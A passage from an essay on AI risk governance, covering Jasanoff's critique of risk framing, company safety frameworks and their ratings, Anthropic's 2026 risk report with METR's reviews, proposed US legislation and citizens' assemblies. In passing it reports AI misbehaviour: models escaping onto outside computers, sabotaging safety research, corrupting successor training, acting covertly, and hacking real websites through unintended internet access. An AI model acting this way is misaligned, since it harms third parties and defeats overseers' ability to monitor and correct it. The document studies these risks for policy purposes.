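**Framing** matters because a badly framed problem leads to a bad solution. Jasanoff warns that people who believe violence is genetic may not look for social causes they could address. Similarly, a regulator who asks only whether the company's model is safe enough may never ask whether medical research needs that model. Suppose a narrower model, trained only on biology, would bring 80 percent of the medical benefit at a hundredth of the risk. The estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the stronger model would still be correct, but the case for licensing it would be much weaker. Jasanoff observes that few governments have a systematic way to revise their first framing of a problem. The National Research Council had tried to provide one in *Understanding Risk*.

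Averaging a risk over everybody hides differences in **vulnerability**. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over 8 billion people, gives each person about a 1 in 8 million chance of dying. If all the deaths would occur in one region of 20 million people, each person there has a 1 in 20,000 chance. Risk analysts can already divide a population into groups, but Jasanoff objects that they usually do so by physical or biological traits and treat the people as passive. History, place and social ties also affect how well people withstand a disaster. In a long power cut, a patient who needs an electric ventilator is safer if the neighbours own a generator and know to bring it round. Local people are more likely than AI specialists to know such things.

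**Distribution** is also missing from the panel's figure, since the chance of disaster is the same whether the company sells its medicines cheaply everywhere or only to the rich. Jasanoff thinks governments often use ethics committees to reassure the public at the end of the process, and that "ethics" does not cover all the economic changes a technology brings. European officials briefly considered making the social and economic effects of biotechnology a "fourth hurdle" for approval, but dropped the idea. She wants citizens, experts and decision-makers to discuss who gains and who loses, starting in the early stages of research.

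**Learning** is difficult because people can agree that something failed but disagree about why. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, the developer might blame a badly configured test, its engineers might blame a rushed schedule, and the other company might blame a lack of regulation. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and the panel's original probability does not help anyone choose between them. Jasanoff wants people to compare such explanations openly instead of looking for a single cause, partly because those in power and those they exclude may see a problem's origins differently.

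The questions about vulnerability and learning matter less if the feared disaster is human extinction, because everyone would die and nobody would be left to hold an inquiry. Both questions could still help with earlier, smaller incidents.

People who believe in separating facts from values could also use the four questions as a list of further estimates to request from experts. An economist could forecast the price of the medicines, and an engineer could say which hospitals would lose power. But somebody has to choose what goes on the list, and Jasanoff argues that experts should not choose alone.

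### Doubts about participation

Jasanoff expects public involvement to improve the answers to these questions, but she lists several ways it can fail. People may lack the specialised knowledge or the money to use formal procedures. They may join too late to propose an alternative to the option officials already favour. Some exercises are one-off events with no lasting influence, such as consensus conferences, in which a small group of citizens questions experts and writes a report. Openness can also intensify a conflict. And if officials let citizens discuss only a risk assessment, citizens may have no chance to question how officials framed the problem.

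The doubt about knowledge partly supports sceptics who say that lay people do not understand machine learning. A citizen who does not know that a biology-only model is possible is unlikely to ask for one. Jasanoff calls for a change in the "culture of governance", but this does not explain how the citizen would find out that such models are possible.

The last two doubts conflict, because letting citizens question everything gives the opposing sides more to fight about, while letting officials narrow the agenda may exclude the most important objections. Jasanoff predicts that participation built around the four focal points would produce richer discussion without hardening positions. She gives no example of a group that has used the focal points, and she compares them to pebbles thrown into a pond "with untested force".

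Official participation also tends to leave out the stage when companies design their products. In 1998 a small American cotton-seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, which would prevent farmers from saving seed for the next year. Rumours spread that the agricultural company Monsanto would buy the firm. Campaigners named the technique the "Terminator" and forced Monsanto to back down while the product was still years from the market. Jasanoff reads this as the public assessing a technology for itself because official processes had failed. The case shows that outsiders can raise questions about distribution early and without an invitation. But campaigners win by applying pressure, which could also stop a useful product.

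The governments of Australia, Colombia and the United States have already asked the public to comment on AI risk. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared these requests in *Lost in Translation* and found that none of the governments made a special effort to hear from a diverse public, and that policymakers did not respond adequately to the concerns people raised. Aaronson and Moreno recommend more education about AI, among other reforms. Education would address Jasanoff's doubt about knowledge, but better-informed comments won't help if officials ignore them.

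### When officials mistake disagreement for ignorance

Officials may dismiss public objections as mistakes. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), the sociologist Brian Wynne criticises what he calls the public deficit model, which attributes opposition to a technology to something the public lacks, usually scientific knowledge. In the 1970s, for example, scientists compared the risk of dying from a nuclear plant's routine radiation with everyday risks such as driving, and concluded that opponents exaggerated the danger. Wynne replies that this comparison left out much of what worried people, including illness short of death, long-lived waste, nuclear weapons, civil liberties and how many more plants would follow. Someone could accept the scientists' risk estimate and still object on any of these grounds.

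Wynne accepts that the public is often ignorant of science. In European surveys in the 1990s, more than 30 percent of people seemed to believe that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. He denies that such ignorance causes mistrust. That goes too far, because someone who thinks ordinary tomatoes have no genes may well find modified ones more alarming. But teaching biology would not address a farmer's objection to depending on one company for seed.

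Scientists have proposed other deficits. Robert May, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought people wrongly expected life to be free of risk and science to be certain. Wynne calls the supposed demand for zero risk largely a myth. In research he cites, which asked open questions instead of offering fixed answers, people typically assumed that a new technology would have effects nobody had predicted. They did not usually want to stop it because of this. They wanted officials to admit the problem and have a plan for surprises, run by institutions that people could hold to account. They also wanted a say in the purposes and interests behind the technology. An AI company would meet none of these requests by repeating its 1 in 1,000 estimate, but it would partly meet one by publishing a tested plan for shutting the model down.

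In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, Wynne (2008) traces the mistake to the habit of calling such disputes "risk issues". Officials who do this assume that people care only about risk, and conclude that anyone who disagrees with the experts has rejected or misunderstood the science. He also criticises the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who, as he reads them, would leave framing to democratic institutions and knowledge to experts, a position close to the division-of-labour argument. Wynne objects that in practice people settle the scientific and political parts of a question together, then present the result to the public as pure science. A defender of the division could reply that citizens should agree on the framing before experts start work. That would answer much of the objection if the experts consulted the citizens again whenever the research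 raised a new framing question.

An official can often find out which kind of disagreement it is by asking. The official could ask a citizen who opposes the company's licence whether she would still oppose it if the estimate of 1 in 1,000 were certainly right. If she says no, she disputes the estimate, and she may or may not have misunderstood it. If she says yes, perhaps because she does not want one company to control so much of medicine, teaching her more about machine learning is unlikely to change her mind.

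People do not always say what they think, however. After radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident led to restrictions on sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England, many farmers came to believe that the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant was partly to blame. Wynne interviewed one farmer whose brother worked at the plant. The farmer's contacts in farming elsewhere believed the accusation, but believing it himself threatened some of his local relationships. Other farmers kept quiet about their suspicions to avoid trouble with their neighbours. Members of an assembly whose families work for an AI company might be similarly reluctant to criticise it, so organisers should not take their silence for agreement.

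### Jasanoff on AI

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In an essay for HKS Magazine, Jasanoff argued that the pause mattered less than what people did during it. She cited as a precedent the voluntary moratorium that molecular biologists adopted in 1974, before the Asilomar conference. She thinks the moratorium's reputation for success helped scientists claim that they alone should regulate their research, and that they then framed the problem too narrowly. The public worried about accidental releases of modified organisms, but also about what they would have to eat and what kinds of farming seemed natural.

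She suggests that unease about AI may have similarly varied sources. Some people may dislike how a machine that seems to think blurs the idea of human agency, and others may doubt that it will combine speed with judgment or compassion. An estimate of deaths would capture neither worry. She calls for a long public debate about AI as part of "deliberative democracy".

In a 2024 Harvard Gazette podcast, *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is AI friend or foe?*, Jasanoff complained that people describe AI's benefits in detail but talk about it causing extinction without explaining how. That is a fair criticism of many films and news stories, but Carlsmith had set out one route to catastrophe step by step in 2021. Jasanoff was also, in effect, asking for better prediction, which fits her view that humility complements prediction.

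Jasanoff made a point about framing to Susan Murphy, a statistician on the same podcast who works on algorithms that nudge patients towards healthier behaviour. If the problem is obesity, Jasanoff asked, should society only nudge the patient to eat better, or also discuss how Lunchables, a brand of packaged meal, get into the lunchbox? An evaluator could find Murphy's algorithm safe without considering this question. Jasanoff also described regulation as an ethical act, because it expresses a population's values about where technology should go. But she recalled that when someone at an earlier meeting on nanotechnology asked for a single case in which bioethicists had called for a line of research to stop, nobody could name one.

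### Do the four questions help with a yes-or-no decision?

The same challenge also poses a problem for Jasanoff's own proposal. Suppose a regulator has to grant or refuse the company's licence this month and has put all four questions to the panel. The panel finds that the purpose is good, but poor regions face most of the danger, rich countries will get the medicines first, and nobody is sure how to recognise the early signs of failure. Jasanoff's paper has no rule for deciding how much unfairness or ignorance is too much, so two regulators could agree on every answer and still make opposite decisions.

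Both could appeal to humility. One might refuse the licence because people should not build what they cannot predict, while the other might grant it because governments should not forbid research based on predictions that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly the second position.

The epidemiologist Jay Kaufman made a related objection when Jasanoff applied her ideas to the Covid-19 pandemic in 2021. In Boston Review's *Reaping What We Sow*, he argues that the United States' problem was deep disagreement over values more than overconfidence. He attributes the different responses of Germany and Texas to different priorities, and denies that Taiwan and New Zealand succeeded because their officials were humbler. Kaufman offers little evidence about how certain any of these governments were. Still, he is right that a government that admits uncertainty must still decide whether to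 put individual freedom or collective safety first.

Political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in Boston Review's *The Contours of Ignorance*, worries that humility can excuse ignorance that somebody could have prevented. Influential early models of the pandemic focused on short-term health outcomes and left out harms that researchers could have studied, such as domestic violence and missed childhood vaccinations. An AI company might likewise call an accident unforeseeable after deciding not to pay for the test that would have revealed the danger.

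In *Final Response*, Jasanoff answers that she is recommending institutional mechanisms and a collective practice, not a modest attitude. She adds that officials have to frame a problem correctly to find the right facts. Her 2003 paper supports this reply, since toxicologists could have studied chemicals in combination if someone had framed the task that way. Pamuk's distinction is still useful to a regulator, who can ask of each gap in the evidence whether it is impossible to fill or nobody has tried. If the company could fill the gap with a few months of testing, the regulator has a good reason to refuse the licence until it does.

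The four questions are more helpful when the regulator has options besides yes and no. Wynne criticises a British government science strategy of 2004 that promised public debate early in a technology's development but limited the debate to the technology's impacts, so people could only accept or refuse it as it stood. He wanted them to discuss alternatives, and conditions that might make an otherwise unacceptable technology acceptable. An AI regulator could require the company to sell its medicines cheaply in the regions most at risk, pay for back-up power in those regions' hospitals and give outside investigators full access after any incident. These conditions would do little about a danger of extinction, and the regulator would still need a risk threshold to decide whether that danger was low enough.

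## Who now decides how much AI risk is acceptable?

For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from AI models. Twelve companies had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six other signatories, including the French company Mistral, had not published one.

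### How a safety framework works

The details differ from company to company, but a typical framework has five steps:

1. The company chooses which dangers to track, usually between two and four. Common choices are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model.
2. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold.
3. It tests its models as they improve.
4. If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as better protection against theft or filters that block dangerous requests.
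5. If it cannot make the safeguards good enough, it stops developing or releasing the model.

OpenAI has an unusually precise threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if progress equal to a generation of models took a fifth as long as in 2024, and that pace lasted several months. Most companies are vaguer. They may say that a model must not give attackers "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. Many also keep discretion over what they finally do. xAI, for example, says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

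### The risk tolerance inside a capability threshold

Suppose a company adds safeguards once novices using its model can complete a set of laboratory tasks in 20 percent of trials. A model that scores 19 percent goes on sale with ordinary filters. Suppose ten people a year will try to start an epidemic with that model's help, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. The chance of such an epidemic is then about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the average toll is 10 deaths a year. The company has accepted this risk, although only the 20 percent threshold appears in its framework. A more cautious company with the same beliefs about the model might set the threshold at 5 percent.

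The accepted risk can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper and 100 people a year make an attempt, the same threshold permits an average of 100 deaths. A company would notice only if it monitored the outside world as well as its models. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve companies at 10 percent or less on such monitoring.

Choosing how strong safeguards must be also means choosing how much risk to accept. Suppose a stronger model raises the chance that each attempt succeeds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Safeguards that stop 99 percent of attempts bring the risk back to its old level, but safeguards that stop 90 percent leave it ten times as high. None of the companies had set a measurable standard of this kind for safeguards against misuse.

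Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, allowed themselves to consider competitors when deciding what safeguards to require. Under its May 2025 framework, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. That may be true of each company separately, but if ten companies reason this way, the total risk may grow a great deal without anyone having judged it acceptable.

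Capability thresholds have a good reason behind them, because a company can measure what its model does in a test, whereas the number of would-be attackers is largely a guess. Engineers deciding this week whether to add a filter need something they can measure. But the company must have had some reason for choosing 20 percent over 5 or 50, and it could publish that reason along with its guesses.

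### How the companies scored

Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They published their ratings in December 2025 and have since revised them. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. A company scored zero on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher first scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

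The twelve include four lesser-known companies: G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and Magic, an American start-up.

| Company | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risks | Identifying risks | Governance | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 26% | 49% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 32% | 35% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 17% | 38% | 24% |
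| Meta | 21% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 22% | 12% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% | 25% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 11% | 21% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 18% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% | 7% | 12% |

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent.

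Risk tolerance falls under analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues checked whether the company had stated, at least in words, the most risk it would accept from each danger, and whether it had also expressed that limit as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. They also checked whether the company had sought outside guidance or public input on its tolerance, and whether it had justified any departure from industry norms.

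Eight companies scored at least 25 percent for stating their risk tolerance in words. Meta did best, with 75 percent, because it listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. No company stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity, and none scored above 10 percent on that measure. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of that it would accept. Almost every company scored zero for using outside guidance. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for mentioning research and information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public.

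Companies also define harm differently. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, far lower than OpenAI's. If xAI considers those two losses equally bad, it values a death at about $10 million, a hundred times the figure implied by the Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe. xAI set no tolerance for loss of control.

The overall ranking is only moderately reliable. The researchers chose the weights, as the analysts did in Denver, and other weights would change the order. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The finding about risk tolerance is much more secure, because no choice of weights would produce a high score from a row of near-zero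 scores.

The ratings are also dated, because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the new version drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals do, if it cannot show that the risk is under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

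### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose them, which gives it a reason to promise little.

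The European Union asks more of companies, which can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories must write down and justify their criteria for deciding whether each serious risk is acceptable, and they may go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests underestimate what the model can do, the model improves after testing, or the safeguards work less well than expected. For instance, a company that thinks a model becomes dangerous when novices succeed in 20 percent of trials might act at 10 percent.

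The right margin depends on how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm, so choosing it is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described. The Code initially leaves this judgment to the company. It also lets companies define their criteria by what a model can do, so a company could comply by setting a capability threshold without stating a probability. Still, because the criterion is written down, European officials can question it.

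Both laws build on a practice that specialists consider unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a literature review from April 2026, lists unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, including how to decide which risks to accept. It sorts them into questions without scientific consensus, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, and failures to carry out what everyone agrees on. Under the established standards, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any risks. This order matters because a company that sets its criteria after seeing the test results can choose ones its model will pass. The standards also include consultation at every stage, but the review omits it to keep its scope manageable.

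### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company judges AI risk in practice. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including one stronger than any it had released. One part assesses the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the report's definition, under which a model's computation is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a fully informed, reasonable person would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. Someone therefore has to make an ethical judgment to decide what counts as misalignment.

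Anthropic breaks the risk down with a formula:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

To use invented numbers, if a kind of misalignment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and would kill 100,000 people on average, and safeguards would prevent 60 percent of the harm, the expected deaths would be 0.001 × 100,000 × 0.4 = 40. Anthropic applies the formula separately to misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in special ones, and adds the results to get the total risk.

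The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight such ways, such as sabotaging safety research, escaping onto outside computers and corrupting the training of later models.

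Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. Mowshowitz explains that the eight claims together still pointed to "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. He agrees with the rating but points out that one of the claims already puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", so the overall risk cannot be lower than that.

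He is less convinced by the list of dangers. A company can explain why each of eight disasters is unlikely, but that does little to rule out a ninth it has not thought of. The analysis also leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work by AI systems, which could do serious damage too. And he doubts that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

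METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

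### The estimate, the standard of proof and the verdict

METR's two conclusions are compatible because one is an estimate of the risk and the other is about how strong the evidence must be before anyone relies on that estimate.

Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent confident that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company's methods have missed something and the true figure is 1 in 100. The best guess is 1 in 10,000. The average is

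0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900. If a regulator's risk threshold is 1 in 1,000, the model passes easily on the best guess and narrowly fails on the average. It also fails if the regulator wants to be 95 percent sure that the risk is below the threshold. The reviewer's evidence is the same in all three cases. Which rule to apply depends on how bad it would be to rely on a mistaken estimate.

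Whether a low risk is acceptable is a separate question. In its report, Anthropic discusses the benefits of being at the frontier of AI development, and considers both the total risk and how much it adds to the risk its rivals already impose. So the company estimates the danger, decides how much evidence is enough, and judges whether its own work is worth the risk.

Outsiders have limited power to correct Anthropic's report. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. METR published its criticism, so the arrangement allowed some independent scrutiny, but Anthropic was not obliged to act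 on the criticism.

METR has also examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reworded its threshold for automated research in the August report. Better knowledge can justify such a change, but if a company can redefine a threshold it has to obey, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has corrected the threshold or relaxed it.

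Readers could not check METR's reasoning about AI research. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cautious and optimistic readers might therefore have drawn different conclusions from it, but the public had to rely on METR's.

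### Who would decide under the proposals of late 2026?

Amodei and several members of Congress want the US government to have more say. Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public petition organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, makes a much broader demand.

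| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Outline for legislation | The government could block risky training. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposal in Congress | A regulator could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
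| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposal in Congress | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A regulator could block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended harm to third parties |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, with part to be rewritten | The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
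| Statement on Superintelligence | Petition | Nobody could develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it |

The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the MONITOR Act, a model can't be released until the regulator approves it, which puts the company at a disadvantage, while Anthropic's draft favours the company by requiring the government to prove its case.

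The strictness of the court test would depend on what the government had to prove. If judges required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the threshold would be 50 percent. Under the error-cost formula, that threshold is right only if a needless ban is as bad as a catastrophe, which hardly anyone believes. If the government had to prove only that a serious risk existed, judges would have to decide whether 1 in 1,000 was serious, and would in effect be setting the country's risk tolerance.

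The word "imminent" is also a problem because a model that helps its developer build a far more dangerous successor two years later might never pose an imminent risk, even though blocking it might be the best chance to prevent the disaster. The requirement does protect companies from the real danger that officials will shut down a product out of speculation or political dislike. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin considers the bar enormously high. Mowshowitz himself thinks the draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override a good deal of state law. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

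Under liability, as in the SAFE AI Act, the company would instead weigh the risk against the damages it might have to pay. This is sensible for moderate harms but not for very large ones, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and after human extinction no courts would be left to award damages. If a disaster killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would be $10 trillion. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, the expected harm would be $10 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion would have an expected loss of only $1 billion, so it would take the risk for a profit of $2 billion.

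Amodei's plan relies partly on evaluators who work inside the companies. In September he promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR the same sort of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, too few staff, and close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have the power of the state behind them. The criticism applies to the voluntary arrangement, and the law Amodei proposed in November might meet part of it. But evaluators with legal protection could still only report the size of the risk and the quality of the evidence. An official would have to decide whether to allow the risk.

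The waiting period would help only if reviewers could finish in time. METR described its review of the misalignment claim as relatively lightweight, yet the review appeared 67 days after Anthropic's report.

Under all these American proposals, companies, officials or judges would decide how much risk to accept, and citizens would influence them mainly by voting. The Statement on Superintelligence would instead give the public a direct veto. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work) until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

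The condition on consensus requires scientists to make a value judgment as well as an estimate, even though the Statement looks like the division-of-labour argument, in which scientists judge the facts and citizens the values. Scientists who all put the risk at 1 in 10,000 might still disagree about whether that was safe. The condition may also be impossible to meet for a long time. The sceptics and worried specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together still disagreed widely after eight weeks of argument. In practice, the most important part of the Statement may be that the ban stays in place while scientists disagree, so people who signed it have already taken a position on who should bear the burden of proof.

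### Should companies or regulators set the threshold?

The most obvious reason to leave the decision to developers is speed. They release new models every few months, and a company that finds a dangerous fault may have to act the same day. Official bodies can be too slow. For example, most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start.

Secrecy is another reason. Publishing a test that shows exactly how a model helps with a biological weapon could help an attacker, and Anthropic's worry about helping other developers move faster has some merit if faster progress is part of the danger. Company staff and officials with security clearance can study such evidence without publishing it.

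A permanent body can also be more consistent than the public. Slovic and colleagues found that people's answers about unfamiliar risks vary with the wording of the question. A regulator with a written rule can treat similar models alike. This is a better argument for regulators than for companies, because a harm may now be large enough to cross xAI's threshold but far too small to cross OpenAI's.

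The main objection to letting companies decide is that they profit from accepting more risk than the public would. Even sincere people can persuade themselves that a threshold was badly drawn once keeping to it would lose them money. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, had dropped the thresholds. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to find a way around a threshold that its model has crossed if the crossing seems harmless. He also expects the companies to take precautions when a model is obviously dangerous but has crossed no threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the judgment of the people running the companies.

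Regulators don't earn money from the models, and they answer to elected politicians, which would meet Dahl's objection to guardians. But they depend on companies for information, and the industry may shape the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Regulators may also be more cautious than most citizens would want, because the public will blame them for a disaster but not for a cure that came too late.

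Speed and secrecy are good reasons to let specialists run the tests and apply a threshold, but much weaker reasons to let them choose the risk tolerance behind it. A legislature could spend a year deciding whether a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people is acceptable in return for faster medical research, and nobody would need to see a classified test to take part. Officials could then apply the answer to a new model within days. Specialists would still have to work out which test score corresponds to that risk, which would require deciding which borderline trials to count as successes and how wide a safety margin to leave.

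## How can a citizens' panel judge AI risk without inheriting its experts' values?

Setting a maximum acceptable risk would be a new task for a citizens' panel on AI. In three public exercises between 2023 and 2025, participants ranked their concerns or proposed rules, but none said how likely a disaster would have to be before a project should stop.

### What AI panels have been asked

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies ways to bring public input into technology, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the national population in age, income and region. It asked them what they would most want to ensure in making AI safe for the public. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time, voted for one, and could add their own. Staff had written 92 of the 136 statements, but participants had written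 the five most popular. The top statement was a wish that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely on them too much. A call to drop regulation and let AI "run wild" came last.

The Project chose the question and wanted answers that would help companies decide what to test for. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond. The Project's purpose limited what participants could say. Moderators removed the statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because they did not think anyone could act on it, although a legislature could, even if OpenAI would not.

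The ranking also doesn't show how much risk participants would accept. Two people could both rank misuse first, even if one would accept a 1 in 100 chance of a serious attack and the other only 1 in a million. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists "what constitutes appropriate risk" among the choices that a few people now make for everyone else, but the 2023 participants did not get to make that one either.

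In the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, forty randomly selected residents met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. Zhang, who led the research team, describes the assembly in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024). The sessions covered AI systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. The agenda included risk assessment, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Public Opinion on AI*, but Zhang does not say what level of risk participants would accept. Most participants wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm.

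They also agreed that an AI system does serious harm if it violates people's rights, even when it is "technically correct". This is a judgment about what counts as harm, and it affects the estimate as well as the decision. An expert who measured only how often a face recognition system misidentified people would have missed such harm.

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days on AI and had more control over their agenda. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they narrowed eight groups of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by people. They also wanted limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but did not say how strict these should be. None of the proposals sets a risk threshold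 that an official could use to decide whether to license the company's stronger model.

Even if they had set one, it might not have matched the public's. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, and only 177 volunteered for all four days. The volunteers were more educated than the people who only answered the survey, though the final draw corrected for this.

### What risk do people say they would accept?

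Surveys reach more people, but most show only that the public wants caution. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Respondents chose proposals that prioritized safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that prioritized innovation. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too weak to rule out chance.

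Respondents with high incomes, degrees, and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else did. AI experts and senior officials mostly belong to this group, so their risk tolerance may not match the public's. But a regulator can't derive a numerical risk limit from a preference for safety over innovation.

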